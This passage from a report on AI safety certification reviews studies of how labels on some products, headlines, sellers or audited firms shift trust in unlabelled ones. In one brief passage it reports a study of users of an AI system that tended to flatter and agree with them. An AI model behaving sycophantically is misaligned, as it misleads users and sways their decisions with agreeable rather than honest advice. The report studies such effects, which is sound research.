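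In their first study, Pennycook and colleagues recruited 5,271 Americans online in the summer of 2017 and showed each 12 true and 12 false political headlines. For a randomly chosen group, six of the false headlines carried the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The warnings made those headlines seem slightly less accurate. On a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate), people rated the tagged headlines 0.187 on average, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in the group that saw no tags.

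The average rating of untagged headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. A difference of about 0.01 on this scale is tiny and took a very large sample to detect, but it was still about a third as large as the effect of the warnings themselves. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% answered that someone had checked the headline and verified it.

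Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) at Dartmouth College had tested the same question a few months earlier, in May 2017. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, they showed online participants six false and three true headlines, and tagged four of the false ones for some groups. On a scale from 1 to 4, belief in the untagged false headlines was 0.02 points higher when the others had a "Disputed" tag and 0.04 points higher when they had a "Rated false" tag. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the effect that Pennycook and colleagues found is equivalent to about 0.03 points on this scale, and Clayton and colleagues note that their sample was too small to detect an effect of that size. Their result is therefore compatible with either a small implied truth effect or none.

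For belief in accuracy, one large study found the effect, but in another the difference was too small to detect. Later work sometimes treats the effect as settled. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, lists it among the known side effects of misinformation warnings.

Clayton and colleagues also found a side effect in the opposite direction. Among participants who saw no tags, first seeing a general warning about misleading articles lowered belief in true headlines by 0.12 points, more than it lowered belief in false ones. A campaign for AI certification could have a similar effect if its message is that companies' safety claims are unreliable. Every developer's claims would then lose some credibility, including those of truthful companies.

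### When true items get labels too

A safety certificate is a positive label, so the most relevant experiment in this research is one in which Pennycook and colleagues marked true headlines as well as false ones. In February 2019 they asked 1,568 people who share political content on social media whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, half of them true. One group saw no stamps. A second saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third saw those stamps and a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The researchers told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and explained what a missing stamp could mean in their group.

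| Headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, willingness to share unstamped false headlines rose by 6.4 percentage points. The effect was much larger than in the first study, probably because the stamps were harder to miss and came with an explanation. It was also about as large as the benefit of a "TRUE" stamp for true headlines. In this group, 38.3% of participants said that unstamped headlines had been checked and verified.

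People could have reacted even more strongly. Once 12 of the 16 false headlines had stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true. Someone who knew that half the headlines were true, and had no other way of judging them, should have gone from 50% to 80% confidence in an unstamped one. Sharing is not the same as belief, and readers had their own views about each story, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a rise of a few points fits Jin and colleagues' finding that people draw conclusions from what is missing, but weaker ones than the evidence allows.

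The "TRUE" stamps reversed the effect. People who saw them were less willing to consider sharing unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps. Their odds of doing so were about a fifth lower (odds ratio 0.805).

Pennycook and colleagues' model had predicted no change here. If fact-checkers stamp both the true and the false headlines they examine, a missing stamp means only that they have not examined that headline, so readers should not change their belief in it. The same reasoning applies to the auditors in the previous section who check at random and publish every result.

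Pennycook and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that people consider more than accuracy when they decide what to share. Someone might not want to be seen sharing an unchecked story when verified ones are available. Alternatively, some people may have suspected that fact-checkers had tried and failed to confirm the unstamped stories. The researchers asked participants about sharing, not belief, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

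If the reversal does reflect belief, people were wrong to trust the unstamped headlines less. The researchers chose at random which headlines to stamp, so the unstamped ones were no less likely to be true than before. True headlines lost about five points and false ones about three. A developer whose claims are true could lose credibility in the same way, just because an auditor assessed its competitors first.

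The experiment cannot show how large the discount would be for AI developers, mainly because fact-checkers choose which headlines to examine and publishers cannot keep a bad verdict private. Developers usually decide for themselves whether to seek a certificate, and they may be able to hide a failure. A missing certificate can therefore be evidence about the developer, whereas a missing stamp in this experiment was uninformative. People should react more strongly to the missing certificate, but the experiment did not test whether they notice the difference.

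Participants also saw stamps on three quarters of the headlines, so an unstamped one stood out, whereas an uncertified developer looks normal when only a few developers have certificates. The experiment that used only warnings is closer to a system in which outside testers publish only the dangerous failures they find. Under that system, models the testers hadn't named would tend to gain credibility, even if nobody had tested them.

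### Certified and unsupported claims in a market

In *Signaling Corporate Social Responsibility*, Etilé and Teyssier (2012) built a laboratory market where sellers could either earn a certificate or simply claim to deserve one, a choice absent from the studies of headlines and secret numbers. In each of 22 sessions in Paris, eight sellers and twelve buyers traded a virtual good for 20 periods, using an experimental currency in which eight units were worth one euro.

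Each seller chose a production cost of at least 20 per item and a price no lower than that cost. Any cost above 20 went to a real charity, and the size of this donation was the item's quality. Buyers had to purchase at least four items per period and kept the money they did not spend. They never learned how much a seller had donated, even after buying, which made the item a credence good.

Etilé and Teyssier ran four versions of the market. In the first, sellers had no labels. In the second, a seller could use a label only by donating at least 5 per item, which the organisers guaranteed. Certification cost nothing beyond the donation. In the third, any seller could use the label, but one who donated less than 5 had a one in three chance that a warning would appear next to the offer. The fourth added an identifying letter for each seller to the third version's rules, so buyers could remember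 who had misled them. The table gives averages for periods 6 to 20.

| Market | Labelled share of sales | Price, labelled | Price, unlabelled | Donation, labelled | Donation, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | – | 22.50 | – | 0.39 |
| Certified labels | 28% | 27.39 | 21.31 | 5.18 | 0.05 |
| Unsupported labels | 93% | 23.53 | 22.57 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Unsupported labels, identifiable sellers | 65% | 23.16 | 20.24 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

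Certification worked as Spence's model predicts. Sellers who donated could prove it, and some buyers paid about 6 more for their goods. Unlabelled goods sold for 1.19 (about 5%) less than goods in the market without labels, although the evidence for this difference is weak because there were so few sessions (p = 0.068). Average donations per item rose from 0.39 to 1.50, but the quality of unlabelled goods fell from a low level to almost nothing.

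This comes close to the comparison needed to measure a discount on uncertified claims, but unlabelled items now came with almost no donation, which justified a lower price in any case. Buyers may have paid less because they trusted unlabelled sellers less, because the buyers who cared about donations had moved to labelled goods, or because sellers who no longer donated could afford to charge less.

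With unsupported labels, almost every seller used the label, so buyers could not use it to identify the generous ones. Buyers still paid 23.53 for a labelled item, about 1 more than in the market with no labels, even though the donation was not measurably larger. Sellers' total profits were 8.3% higher. Etilé and Teyssier call this a halo effect, in which a label's presence alone makes people willing to pay more. The evidence is mixed. In their analysis, the increase in individual sellers' profits was statistically significant, but the difference in price between the two markets was not (p = 0.27).

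Many buyers also apparently needed a warning to spot false claims that they could have detected from the price. A seller who charges less than 25 cannot be donating 5 per item, because the price would not cover the cost. A warning next to such an offer therefore adds no information. Yet in the market with unsupported labels, offers priced below 25 had an average market share of 17% with a warning and 29% without one.

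Letting buyers identify sellers did little to reduce false labelling, partly because buyers seldom penalised sellers for past lies. Sellers lost sales while a warning appeared next to their offer, but in the next period their market share was no lower than that of sellers who had not been caught. The working paper still concluded that labels separated better sellers from worse ones in this market, though only because unlabelled goods had become so poor. In the published version, Etilé and Teyssier (2016) conclude that only third-party certification did so.

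This bears on the previous section's argument that a large developer's reputation can substitute for a certificate. Buyers in Etilé and Teyssier's experiment had a simple record to remember, and the organisers exposed about a third of the false labels. Readers of AI safety claims have less information to judge by. However, journalists, regulators and competitors keep track of broken promises, and a company has more to lose than a student playing for a few euros in an experiment.

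Etilé and Teyssier kept certified and unsupported labels in separate markets, although they note that real markets often contain both. Uncertified sellers in their certified market could not claim to be generous, so they resembled companies that say nothing about safety more than companies that publish their own safety reports. In a market with both kinds of label, buyers might become more sceptical of the unsupported label because a certified one was available. They might also confuse the two, and certification would then make the unsupported claims more valuable.

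## Do labels on some AI systems reduce trust in the others?

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) found that people rated an unlabelled AI system lower if they had also been shown a labelled one. On a seven-point scale, the label raised trust in the labelled system's competence by about 0.8 points and lowered trust in the other system's by about 0.3. They know of no earlier study that showed this for AI certificates. But experiments have produced conflicting results on whether labels change trust in AI at all, and if a label persuades nobody, it gives people no reason to distrust systems without one.

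### An experiment with two systems

The experiment had 846 participants, nearly all living in the United Kingdom. Each read about and rated two fictional AI systems. Some read about systems that make important decisions. MyJob decides whether an applicant gets a job interview, and MyUni decides whether a university considers someone for a degree course. The others read about MyMusic and MySeries, which recommend songs and television series.

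The researchers also randomly assigned participants to two arms. In the "prior exposure" arm, MyJob or MyMusic had a certification label, and MyUni or MySeries did not. In the other arm, neither system had one. The label listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI drawn up by a European Commission expert group. A note explained that a foundation specialising in AI trustworthiness had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system.

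All participants read that some AI systems have received a certification label. Next to each unlabelled system, they also read that it "has not received a certification label."

Participants then rated statements about each system from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements covered trust in its competence (such as "MyJob is competent"), emotional trust (such as "MyJob cares about my well-being"), and the intention to use systems like it. The table shows the average ratings.

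| | MyJob or MyMusic, labelled | MyJob or MyMusic, unlabelled | Gain from the label | MyUni or MySeries, other system labelled | MyUni or MySeries, neither labelled | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | 0.79 | 3.92 | 4.21 | 0.29 |
| Emotional trust | 4.69 | 3.75 | 0.94 | 3.53 | 3.66 | 0.13 |
| Intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 3.32 | 0.29 |

After adjusting for how well people said they understood AI, de Almeida and colleagues estimated a loss of 0.30 points in trust in competence (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.47) and 0.29 points in intention to use (0.10 to 0.48). The loss in competence was a little over a third of what the labelled system gained on that measure, and the loss in intention to use was a little under half. Both losses are small compared with the differences between people, whose ratings of competence typically varied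 by about 1.25 points around the average.

The loss of emotional trust was not statistically significant. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people learn mainly about competence from a label, whereas an emotional bond takes time to form. Their data fit this explanation poorly, because the label raised emotional trust in the labelled system by 0.94 points, slightly more than it raised trust in competence. The confidence interval for the loss of emotional trust runs from a gain of 0.02 to a loss of 0.28, so the true loss could be almost as large as the other two.

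Whether to believe a company's safety claims depends on its honesty as well as its skill. But the questions about integrity were part of the emotional trust scale, where the evidence for lower trust in unlabeled systems is weakest.

### Why the drop within one group is misleading

People in the arm with a label rated the labelled system's competence at 5.06 and the unlabelled system's at 3.92. The published difference is 1.15 points, nearly four times the estimated discount. It is a gap of the kind described in the first section, and the other arm makes it possible to split it up:

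1.15 ≈ 0.79 (gain from the label) + 0.06 (difference between the systems without labels) + 0.29 (discount)

Most of the drop reflects the higher rating of the labelled system, and only about a quarter is a loss to the unlabelled one. For intention to use, the same calculation splits a drop of 1.01 points into 0.64, 0.08 and 0.29.

The 0.79 difference between the labelled and unlabelled systems may not come entirely from the label raising ratings. Participants knew the second system had no label, which may have led them to rate it lower. Ratings from a group that had never heard of AI certificates would have shown how much each effect contributed.

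### What the 0.3 points measure

The same missing group affects how to interpret the discount. Participants in both arms knew that certificates existed and that MyUni or MySeries had none, so in principle they had the same reason to be suspicious. The 0.3 points are the extra effect of seeing a competitor with a label. The full discount could be larger compared with a world without labels, because participants in the arm without labels may already have rated both systems lower.

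Seeing the labelled system could have lowered the other system's rating in at least two ways. Participants may have concluded that certificates were common, because one of the two systems in front of them had a label, even though the text mentioned only "some AI systems". A missing certificate would then seem more suspicious. Or the unlabelled system may simply have looked worse by comparison. De Almeida and colleagues cite older research on this contrast effect, which found that a prominent label on one product makes similar products look less good. The effect doesn't require people to reason about why a label is missing, and it might fade when they judge a system by itself.

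If people trust unlabeled systems less because they infer that certificates are common, they should react less when they learn that few real developers have one. The calculations in the section "When should a missing certificate lower belief in a claim?" show that they would be right to. A contrast effect could appear even if only one developer had a certificate, as long as people saw its product next to the others. The experiment can't separate these two explanations because it did not vary how common labels were.

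It is also unclear how many people in the "prior exposure" arm had already seen a label when they rated the unlabelled system. In the description of the design, the labelled system comes first, but according to a note to the procedure diagram, half of the participants saw the systems in reverse order, with MyUni or MySeries first. If the label stayed with MyJob or MyMusic, half of this arm rated the unlabelled system before seeing a label. Up to that point they had read the same text as the other arm, so the label could not have influenced their ratings.

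The whole effect would then have to come from the other half of participants, at about 0.6 points. With 846 participants, a difference that large between the two orders would have had a better than 90% chance of being statistically significant. De Almeida and colleagues tested whether order changed the results and found no significant effect. That fits better with the labelled system always coming first, in which case 0.3 is the right figure. Their data are public, so anyone can check this by analysing the two orders separately.

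### From fictional systems to real developers

The sentence stating that a system had no label probably made the discount larger than usual, because companies rarely advertise that they lack a certificate. The experiment is closer to the situation of a corporate buyer who uses a checklist to record whether each supplier is certified.

The sentence also left out why the system had no label. Readers could imagine that it had failed the assessment, that its developer had never applied, or that nobody had checked it yet. A real developer can explain the missing label, and a believable explanation might reduce the discount. If the developer says nothing, people have to guess, as readers did in the experiment.

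Participants also had little else to judge the systems by, because the systems were invented. People already have opinions about ChatGPT or Grok, so a competitor's label would probably change their views of these products less.

Participants saw no safety claims, which is the study's largest difference from the subject of this report. They read what each system did and whether it had a label, but no developer told them that it had tested the system or found it safe. Trusting a music recommender's competence is also very different from believing that a model cannot help someone make a weapon. De Almeida and colleagues combined the high-stakes and low-stakes systems when they estimated the discount, so the published figure does not show whether people penalise a missing label more when the stakes are higher.

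### Do AI labels work at all?

In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people, chosen to resemble the general population, and interviewed another 12. De Almeida and colleagues later used several of the study's scenarios. Labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, and more so when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease privacy worries but was less able to show whether a system performs well.

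De Almeida and colleagues ran two earlier experiments using only MyJob. In the first, with 128 participants, a simple label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points. In the second, with 232 participants, the same label raised it by 2.06 points, and a version that listed the seven requirements raised it by 2.63, enough to move a rating from below the middle of the scale almost to the top.

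The gain of 0.79 in the third experiment is more believable because its sample was much larger and resembled the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. The first two experiments recruited people through social media and direct messages, and most of them lived in Germany. Contrary to the 2023 survey, the third experiment also found no sign that the label worked better when the stakes were high.

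In *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of seal for AI systems in a preregistered online study. The seals generally did not change trust, although people who trusted the institution behind a seal did trust the system more. The section "What if the certifier is lax or little known?" discusses the issuer's role.

Fischer and colleagues describe one explanation for this result, known as the trust tipping point. On this account, labels help most when people find a system moderately trustworthy, and do little for systems they already trust or strongly distrust. If so, a certificate might do little for a developer with an excellent reputation, and therefore little harm to its rivals.

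The most detailed negative result concerns a robo-advisor, a program that invests money for its users. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in an online study to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser at an online bank invest any part of it. Some received no information about the program's quality, while others read that TÜV, a German inspection organisation known for checking cars, had certified it.

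A third group read that the program had been formally verified, meaning mathematically proven to behave as specified for every possible input. A fourth group had a human adviser instead. The table compares the three groups that had the program.

| | No information | Certified | Formally verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Dependability (1–7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 |
| Sense of understanding the system (1–5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |
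| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof increased trust. The estimates are precise enough that a gain of more than about 0.1 points on the five-point scale is unlikely. The effect in de Almeida and colleagues' experiments was far larger, even allowing for the different scales, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. People invested somewhat more with the verified program, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

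Participants with the verified program felt they understood it better than those who had no information about its quality, and this was the only clear effect. They had read a few sentences about a proof but had learned little about how the program chose investments. A label could therefore make people more confident in their own judgement of a system without making them trust it more.

The wording shown to participants may explain part of the difference between the studies. Tausch and colleagues told participants that the certificate for their robo-advisor, FinBot, "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". They gave a similar warning that the proof did not guarantee appropriate standards and processes. De Almeida and colleagues instead told participants that experts had checked the labelled system against criteria for trustworthy AI, then asked them to rate how trustworthy it was.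 Real certificates usually cover a limited set of properties. If people read those limits, the gain in trust from a certificate may be closer to the gain for FinBot, and any loss of trust in rival systems may also be closer to what that study found.

The comparison groups also differed. Participants who received no information about FinBot's quality had no reason to think that a certificate was missing, whereas participants in de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment were told that one was. But in the first two experiments, the group without a label apparently saw no such statement and still gave much lower ratings, so this difference cannot be the whole explanation.

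Performance mattered more than either form of assurance. Tausch and colleagues later told half the participants that their adviser had gained 10% a year and the other half that it had lost 3% a year, which substantially changed trust and perceived dependability. Users rarely get such feedback on AI safety claims, so labels might have more influence there, though none of these experiments tested this.

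Ratings of trust may also overstate how much labels affect what people do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested negative labels with 2,610 people who used an AI system that tended to flatter and agree with them. Warnings about this tendency lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the warning and the kind of trust, but had little effect on how far the system's advice swayed people. A notice that only identified the system as AI had no detectable effect on how people saw it. De Almeida and colleagues measured trust and intentions but not behaviour, so it is uncertain whether people would avoid an unlabelled system in practice.

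### Labels that can also deliver bad news

Some proposed labels have several levels, like energy labels, so that a poor product carries a visible bad rating, whereas a certificate is either present or absent. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) asked 102 people to rate hypothetical smart fridges and voice assistants before they had heard of any label, then again with labels showing a low, intermediate or high level of data protection. Trust rose with the level shown, and products without a label had received about the same ratings as those at the intermediate level.

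Pfeuffer (2026) mixed labelled and unlabelled products in a second experiment, *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*. Each of 100 people in Germany and Austria rated 16 products: four with a red light for low trustworthiness, four with a yellow light, four with a green light and four with no label. People again rated the unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow light. Their trust in the unlabelled products was not high, averaging 2.54 for the fridges and 2.41 for the voice assistants on a scale from 1 to 5.

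If labels on other products had made people suspicious of the unlabelled ones, ratings of the unlabelled products should have moved closer to the ratings for red lights. They did not noticeably move, which suggests the labels caused little or no suspicion. But the comparison between the two experiments is loose, because they used different people, pictures and criteria. No group in the second experiment saw a market without labels, and ratings of the yellow light could also have shifted.

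Under full unraveling, people would treat a missing label like a red light. Participants did not, and they may have been right. If products lacked a label only because nobody had assessed them yet, it would be correct to assume an average rating, which is yellow when there are equal numbers of red, yellow and green lights.

A label with several levels might therefore harm unassessed developers less than a pass-or-fail certificate does, because people can see what a bad rating looks like and don't have to infer one from a missing label. This would be similar to the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some headlines make the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. But none of the experiments discussed here compared the two kinds of label directly, and de Almeida and colleagues told participants when a system had no label, which could account for some of the difference.

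People who trusted AI more in general, or rated their own knowledge of it more highly, reacted more strongly to the lights, rating products with a green light higher and those with a red light lower. This result was exploratory, and many ratings were near the bottom of the scale, which could have distorted it. It raises the possibility that a label affects knowledgeable listeners more than the general public.

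### The missing experiment

Pfeuffer's second experiment also came closest to testing a company's statements together with labels. Half of the products had an advertising slogan, such as "Listens. Thinks things through." The slogans did not change trust, whether or not the product had a label. But such slogans contain no claim that an auditor could check, and any label was on the same product as the slogan. A label on a rival's product might affect the credibility of a company's statements differently.

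None of these experiments, nor any other study found so far, varied both a developer's explicit safety claim and the label on a rival's system. An experiment that did could show everyone the same uncertified chatbot. Half of the participants would read a statement from its developer saying that the company had tested the model and found no dangerous abilities. Within each half, some would also see a certified rival. De Almeida and colleagues' experiment resembles only the half without the statement.

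Suppose that, without a certified rival, a developer's safety claim raised trust in its chatbot from 4.0 to 4.5. Suppose also that a certified rival lowered trust in the chatbot from 4.0 to 3.7 when the developer made no claim. If the claim then raised trust from 3.7 to 4.2, people would trust the chatbot less, but the claim would have the same effect as before. If the claim raised trust only to 3.8, the rival's label would have removed most of the claim's effect.

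## What happened to uncertified firms in other industries?

After competitors got certificates, uncertified firms did worse in some markets and better in others. Uncertified hosts on the rental site Airbnb earned less after the company certified some homes in their city, although another study of the same certificate found gains. British companies that gave up their audits got worse credit ratings. On a website for freelance work, sellers without a badge got more orders when a few others had one. Customers and lenders in these markets were spending or lending real money, unlike the participants who rated invented AI systems. But the studies mostly measure sales, prices and ratings, which can change without anyone changing their mind about a claim.

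### Homes without the Airbnb Plus badge

In February 2018 Airbnb announced Airbnb Plus, a certificate that hosts could apply for by paying $149. *Role of Reputation Mechanisms for Quality Assurance in a Sharing Economy Platform* (Kim, 2021) lists the requirements, which included a guest rating of at least 4.8 out of 5, no cancellations in the past year and a 100-point inspection of the home. Homes that passed got a badge on the site. Airbnb earns money from bookings, so it was not a fully independent certifier.

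Airbnb launched the certificate in Los Angeles but not in San Diego. *When Certification Backfires* compares uncertified homes in the two cities using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one city from the change in the other. Suppose the average uncertified home's monthly earnings rose from $1,000 to $1,020 in Los Angeles and from $1,000 to $1,070 in San Diego. The estimated effect would be a loss of $50 a month, even though uncertified homes in Los Angeles earned more than before.

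The study found that uncertified homes in Los Angeles lost revenue by this measure. It attributes the loss to a contrast effect, like the one de Almeida and colleagues considered for AI labels. Seeing a certified home makes guests more aware of how little they know about an uncertified one, so they judge it less favourably even if its quality hasn't changed.

Uncertified homes lost less if guests had other evidence of their quality, such as a long run of good reviews or "Superhost" status, which Airbnb gives automatically to hosts with a strong record. Kim's results for certified homes fit this pattern, since guests who learn little from a badge should also learn little from its absence. The badge raised bookings by 10.5% for homes priced below the median but by only about 4% for more expensive ones, whose price may already have suggested quality.

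The loss was also smaller for homes that were harder to compare with certified ones. For example, someone looking for a cheap spare room is unlikely to consider a designer apartment.

Finally, uncertified homes lost less revenue when guests would have had trouble finding a substitute outside Airbnb. Revenue could have fallen because guests trusted uncertified homes less, or because they simply preferred certified ones. If guests had only switched to certified homes on Airbnb, it is not obvious why alternatives elsewhere would matter. The pattern suggests that some guests became warier of uncertified homes and left the site.

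A comparison of two cities is fragile, however, because it assumes that revenue in Los Angeles and San Diego would have moved in parallel without the certificate. A new rental law or a bad tourist season in only one city would look like an effect of the certificate.

Kim instead compared homes within cities, using daily data on around 50,000 listings from July to December 2018. Some uncertified homes gained a certified neighbour within two kilometres in that period. Kim matched them with similar uncertified homes that had no certified neighbour but had a neighbour that a machine-learning model judged to be the same kind of home as the certified ones. This makes it less likely that the results reflect differences between good and bad neighbourhoods.

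Bookings of an uncertified home fell by about 1.5% after a neighbouring home got a certification badge, while bookings of the newly certified homes rose by 7.6%. The evidence for the fall is weak, as it is significant only at the 10% level. A second way of matching homes gave a fall of 3.7%, with similarly weak evidence.

The loss may also have been brief. It was about 2% two and three weeks after the neighbour's certification, but by the fourth week it had shrunk to 1% and was no longer statistically significant. Kim's estimate of $671 a year for each home assumes that the average loss lasts all year. Distrust caused by a missing badge should last as long as guests keep seeing badges on other homes. If the loss did fade, something more temporary may have caused it.

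Search rankings are another possible cause. Airbnb advertised better search placement as a benefit of the certificate, which could have pushed uncertified homes down the page without changing what anyone thought of them. Kim examined the first 200 results in each of eight cities and found a difference in average rank only in Austin, where it was marginally significant. Leaving Austin out did not change the study's results.

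### The same certificate with the opposite result

Wang, Williams and colleagues (2024) found in *Quality Differentiation and Matching Performance in Peer-to-Peer Markets* that Airbnb Plus, a certification program, helped both certified and uncertified homes. Booked nights rose by about 16% in areas where Airbnb launched the program. The data covered more than 236,000 listings in 773 ZIP codes, from six months before the launch to a year after it, according to *Ben Williams looks deeper at premium offerings on peer-to-peer platforms*, a Daniels College of Business article.

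Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to easier searching. Williams explains in the article that travellers who want luxury can choose to see only Plus homes, while those who want something cheaper don't have to look through listings outside their price range. On this account, the badge worked partly by sorting homes, so uncertified homes could gain even if guests learned nothing about their quality.

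Kim's result is compatible with this one. Kim compared homes in the same city in the same week, so any effect that raised bookings across a whole city cancels out. If the certificate had raised every home's bookings by 5% and lowered bookings by 1.5% at homes near a certified one, Kim's method would have detected only the 1.5% drop.

The Los Angeles study, *When Certification Backfires*, is harder to reconcile with that of Wang and colleagues, because a comparison between cities should include any general increase in demand. However, it measured revenue, while the clearest gain for uncertified homes in the Wang study was in bookings. Wang and colleagues found that some uncertified homes could also charge more, but that those they call regular listings gained bookings because of competitive prices. If a host cuts prices by 15% and gets 10% more bookings, revenue falls by 6.5%. That could explain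 part of the disagreement, and differences between cities could explain more.

### A randomised badge

A freelance website ran an experiment that avoids most of these problems. Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht describe it in *One Badge, Many Winners*, a summary of their 2025 article in *Marketing Science*. For 27 days, the site randomly divided 598,772 users into a group that could see a badge on some services and a group that saw no badges. An algorithm chose which services got the badge based on price, rating and number of completed orders. Services, prices and search rankings were the same for both groups, so the experiment comes close to the ideal of comparing identical sellers in a market with badges and one without.

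Among users who saw a badge, orders rose by 40.6% for services with the badge and by 2.2% for services without it. Only about 1.2% of services qualified for the badge, so services without it accounted for two thirds of the extra orders.

Bairathi and colleagues think the badge improved users' opinion of the whole site. People who had seen it in one category later browsed and bought more in other categories, where they saw no badges. Novelty is a less likely explanation, because the effect on clicks grew as people saw the badge more often.

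Services in the same row of search results as a badged one, or in the row directly above or below, lost clicks and orders instead of sharing in the gains. Services priced similarly to a badged one had no significant gain in orders. Kim's analysis of Airbnb, which used two-kilometre circles, may have captured the same kind of local loss.

This is the strongest evidence that certifying some sellers can help the rest, but the benefit depended on conditions that AI developers may not share. Sellers could not apply for the badge, so lacking one did not mean they had avoided scrutiny. The site also hosts every seller and decides whom to highlight, so buyers can reasonably treat its badge as a sign of how carefully it manages the whole market. An auditor hired by one AI developer has no such responsibility for the others.

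### Companies that gave up their audits

Unaudited company accounts resemble unverified safety claims because they are a company's statements about itself that nobody independent has checked. *The impact of voluntary audit on credit ratings* reports that Britain began to exempt small companies from compulsory audits in 1994 and later raised the size limits. Accounting bodies and credit-rating agencies objected that the exemptions could weaken the accounts and people's confidence in them.

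Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, studied companies that were allowed to choose in 2004 whether to keep their audits. Of 5,139 small private companies, about two thirds kept the audit and the rest dropped it immediately, according to Lennox's article *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits* for the Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants (ISCA).

| | Companies that kept the audit | Companies that dropped it |
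|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,440 | 1,699 |
| Audit in 2003 | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Audit in 2004 | Voluntary | None |
| What rating agencies learned from the choice | The company wanted an audit | The company did not want an audit |
| Independent checking of the accounts | Unchanged | Lost |
| Credit rating | Rose | Fell |

An audit can raise a company's rating by providing assurance that someone has checked the figures and by signaling that the company was willing to have them checked. These effects are usually impossible to separate, because a company that volunteers for an audit provides both at once.

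The companies that kept their audits make it possible to separate the signal sent by choosing an audit from the assurance the audit provides. Auditors had checked their accounts in both years, but in 2004 these companies paid for an audit that was no longer required. Their ratings improved, even after Lennox and Pittman controlled for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance.

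The downgrades are harder to interpret because they could have either of two causes. When the other companies stopped their audits, rating agencies could no longer rely on an auditor's check, which justifies more caution even if a company stopped only to save money. The agencies also learned that these companies preferred to go without an audit.

The upgrades roughly indicate how much of the downgrade came from the signal. If the choice to keep or drop the audit only helped the agencies sort companies, and their average opinion of all 5,139 stayed the same, the total gain of the companies that kept the audit would equal the total loss of those that dropped it. About twice as many kept it, so the signal would have lowered the rating of each company that dropped it by about twice as much as it raised the rating of each of the others. Any further drop would be due to the lost assurance. This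 is only an approximation, because credit ratings don't rise and fall in even steps.

Audit fees suggest that the two groups did differ. In 2003, when every company in the sample had to have an audit, those that later dropped it paid £4,270 on average and those that kept it paid £5,680. A significant difference remained after Lennox and Pittman accounted for company size and audit firm. Lennox concludes that the companies that dropped the audit had been spending as little as possible on it. This makes the agencies' inference more reasonable, but it doesn't show that these companies were less likely to repay their debts, which is what a credit rating measures.

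The companies also chose whether to keep the audit. A company that expected to grow might have kept it to impress lenders, and a rating agency might have heard about the company's prospects from other sources. Its rating could then have improved for reasons that have little to do with the audit. Controls for size and performance remove only the part of this effect that already appears in the company's figures.

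Rating agencies are far more attentive to missing audits than ordinary buyers are to missing badges. In 2016, when the audit exemption covered companies with up to £10.2 million in turnover, the agency Graydon told Accountancy Age (*Unaudited accounts risk credit rating and wider economy*, 2016) that companies giving up their audits risked a worse rating and less credit. This was one agency's warning, and it did not measure the effect. Still, a lender that openly treats a missing audit as bad news does not have to work out what silence means, whereas the players in Jin and colleagues' laboratory game did.

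### A stricter badge on eBay

How people should view an uncertified seller depends on which other sellers are uncertified. In September 2009, eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge that was harder to get because it required a very low rate of complaints and poor ratings. The share of sellers with a badge fell from around 10% to about 4%, which suddenly changed the makeup of the uncertified group.

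*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) predicted that sellers who had never had a badge would benefit. Suppose a market has two excellent sellers of quality 3, three decent ones of quality 2 and five poor ones of quality 1. Buyers see only whether a seller has a badge, and they pay a price equal to the average quality of that seller's group.

| | Easy badge (excellent and decent sellers) | Strict badge (excellent sellers only) |
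|---|---|---|
| Price with a badge | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Price without a badge | 1.0 | 1.4 |

When the decent sellers lose their badge, their price drops from 2.4 to 1.4, even though no seller's quality has changed. The poor sellers' price rises from 1.0 to 1.4 because buyers now group them with the decent sellers.

As predicted, eBay sellers who lost the badge got lower prices relative to others, while those who had never had one got higher prices. Hui and colleagues also compared about 400 product categories, which lost between less than 10% and as much as half of their badged sellers. The price changes were more noticeable in the categories that lost a larger share of them.

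More sellers also entered those categories. For every additional 10% drop in the share of badged sellers, the rate of entry was 1.2% higher over the next three months. The effect had disappeared in the second half of the year. Most of these entrants already sold other things on eBay. But new sellers usually lack the sales record needed for a badge, so buyers' views of unbadged sellers matter to them.

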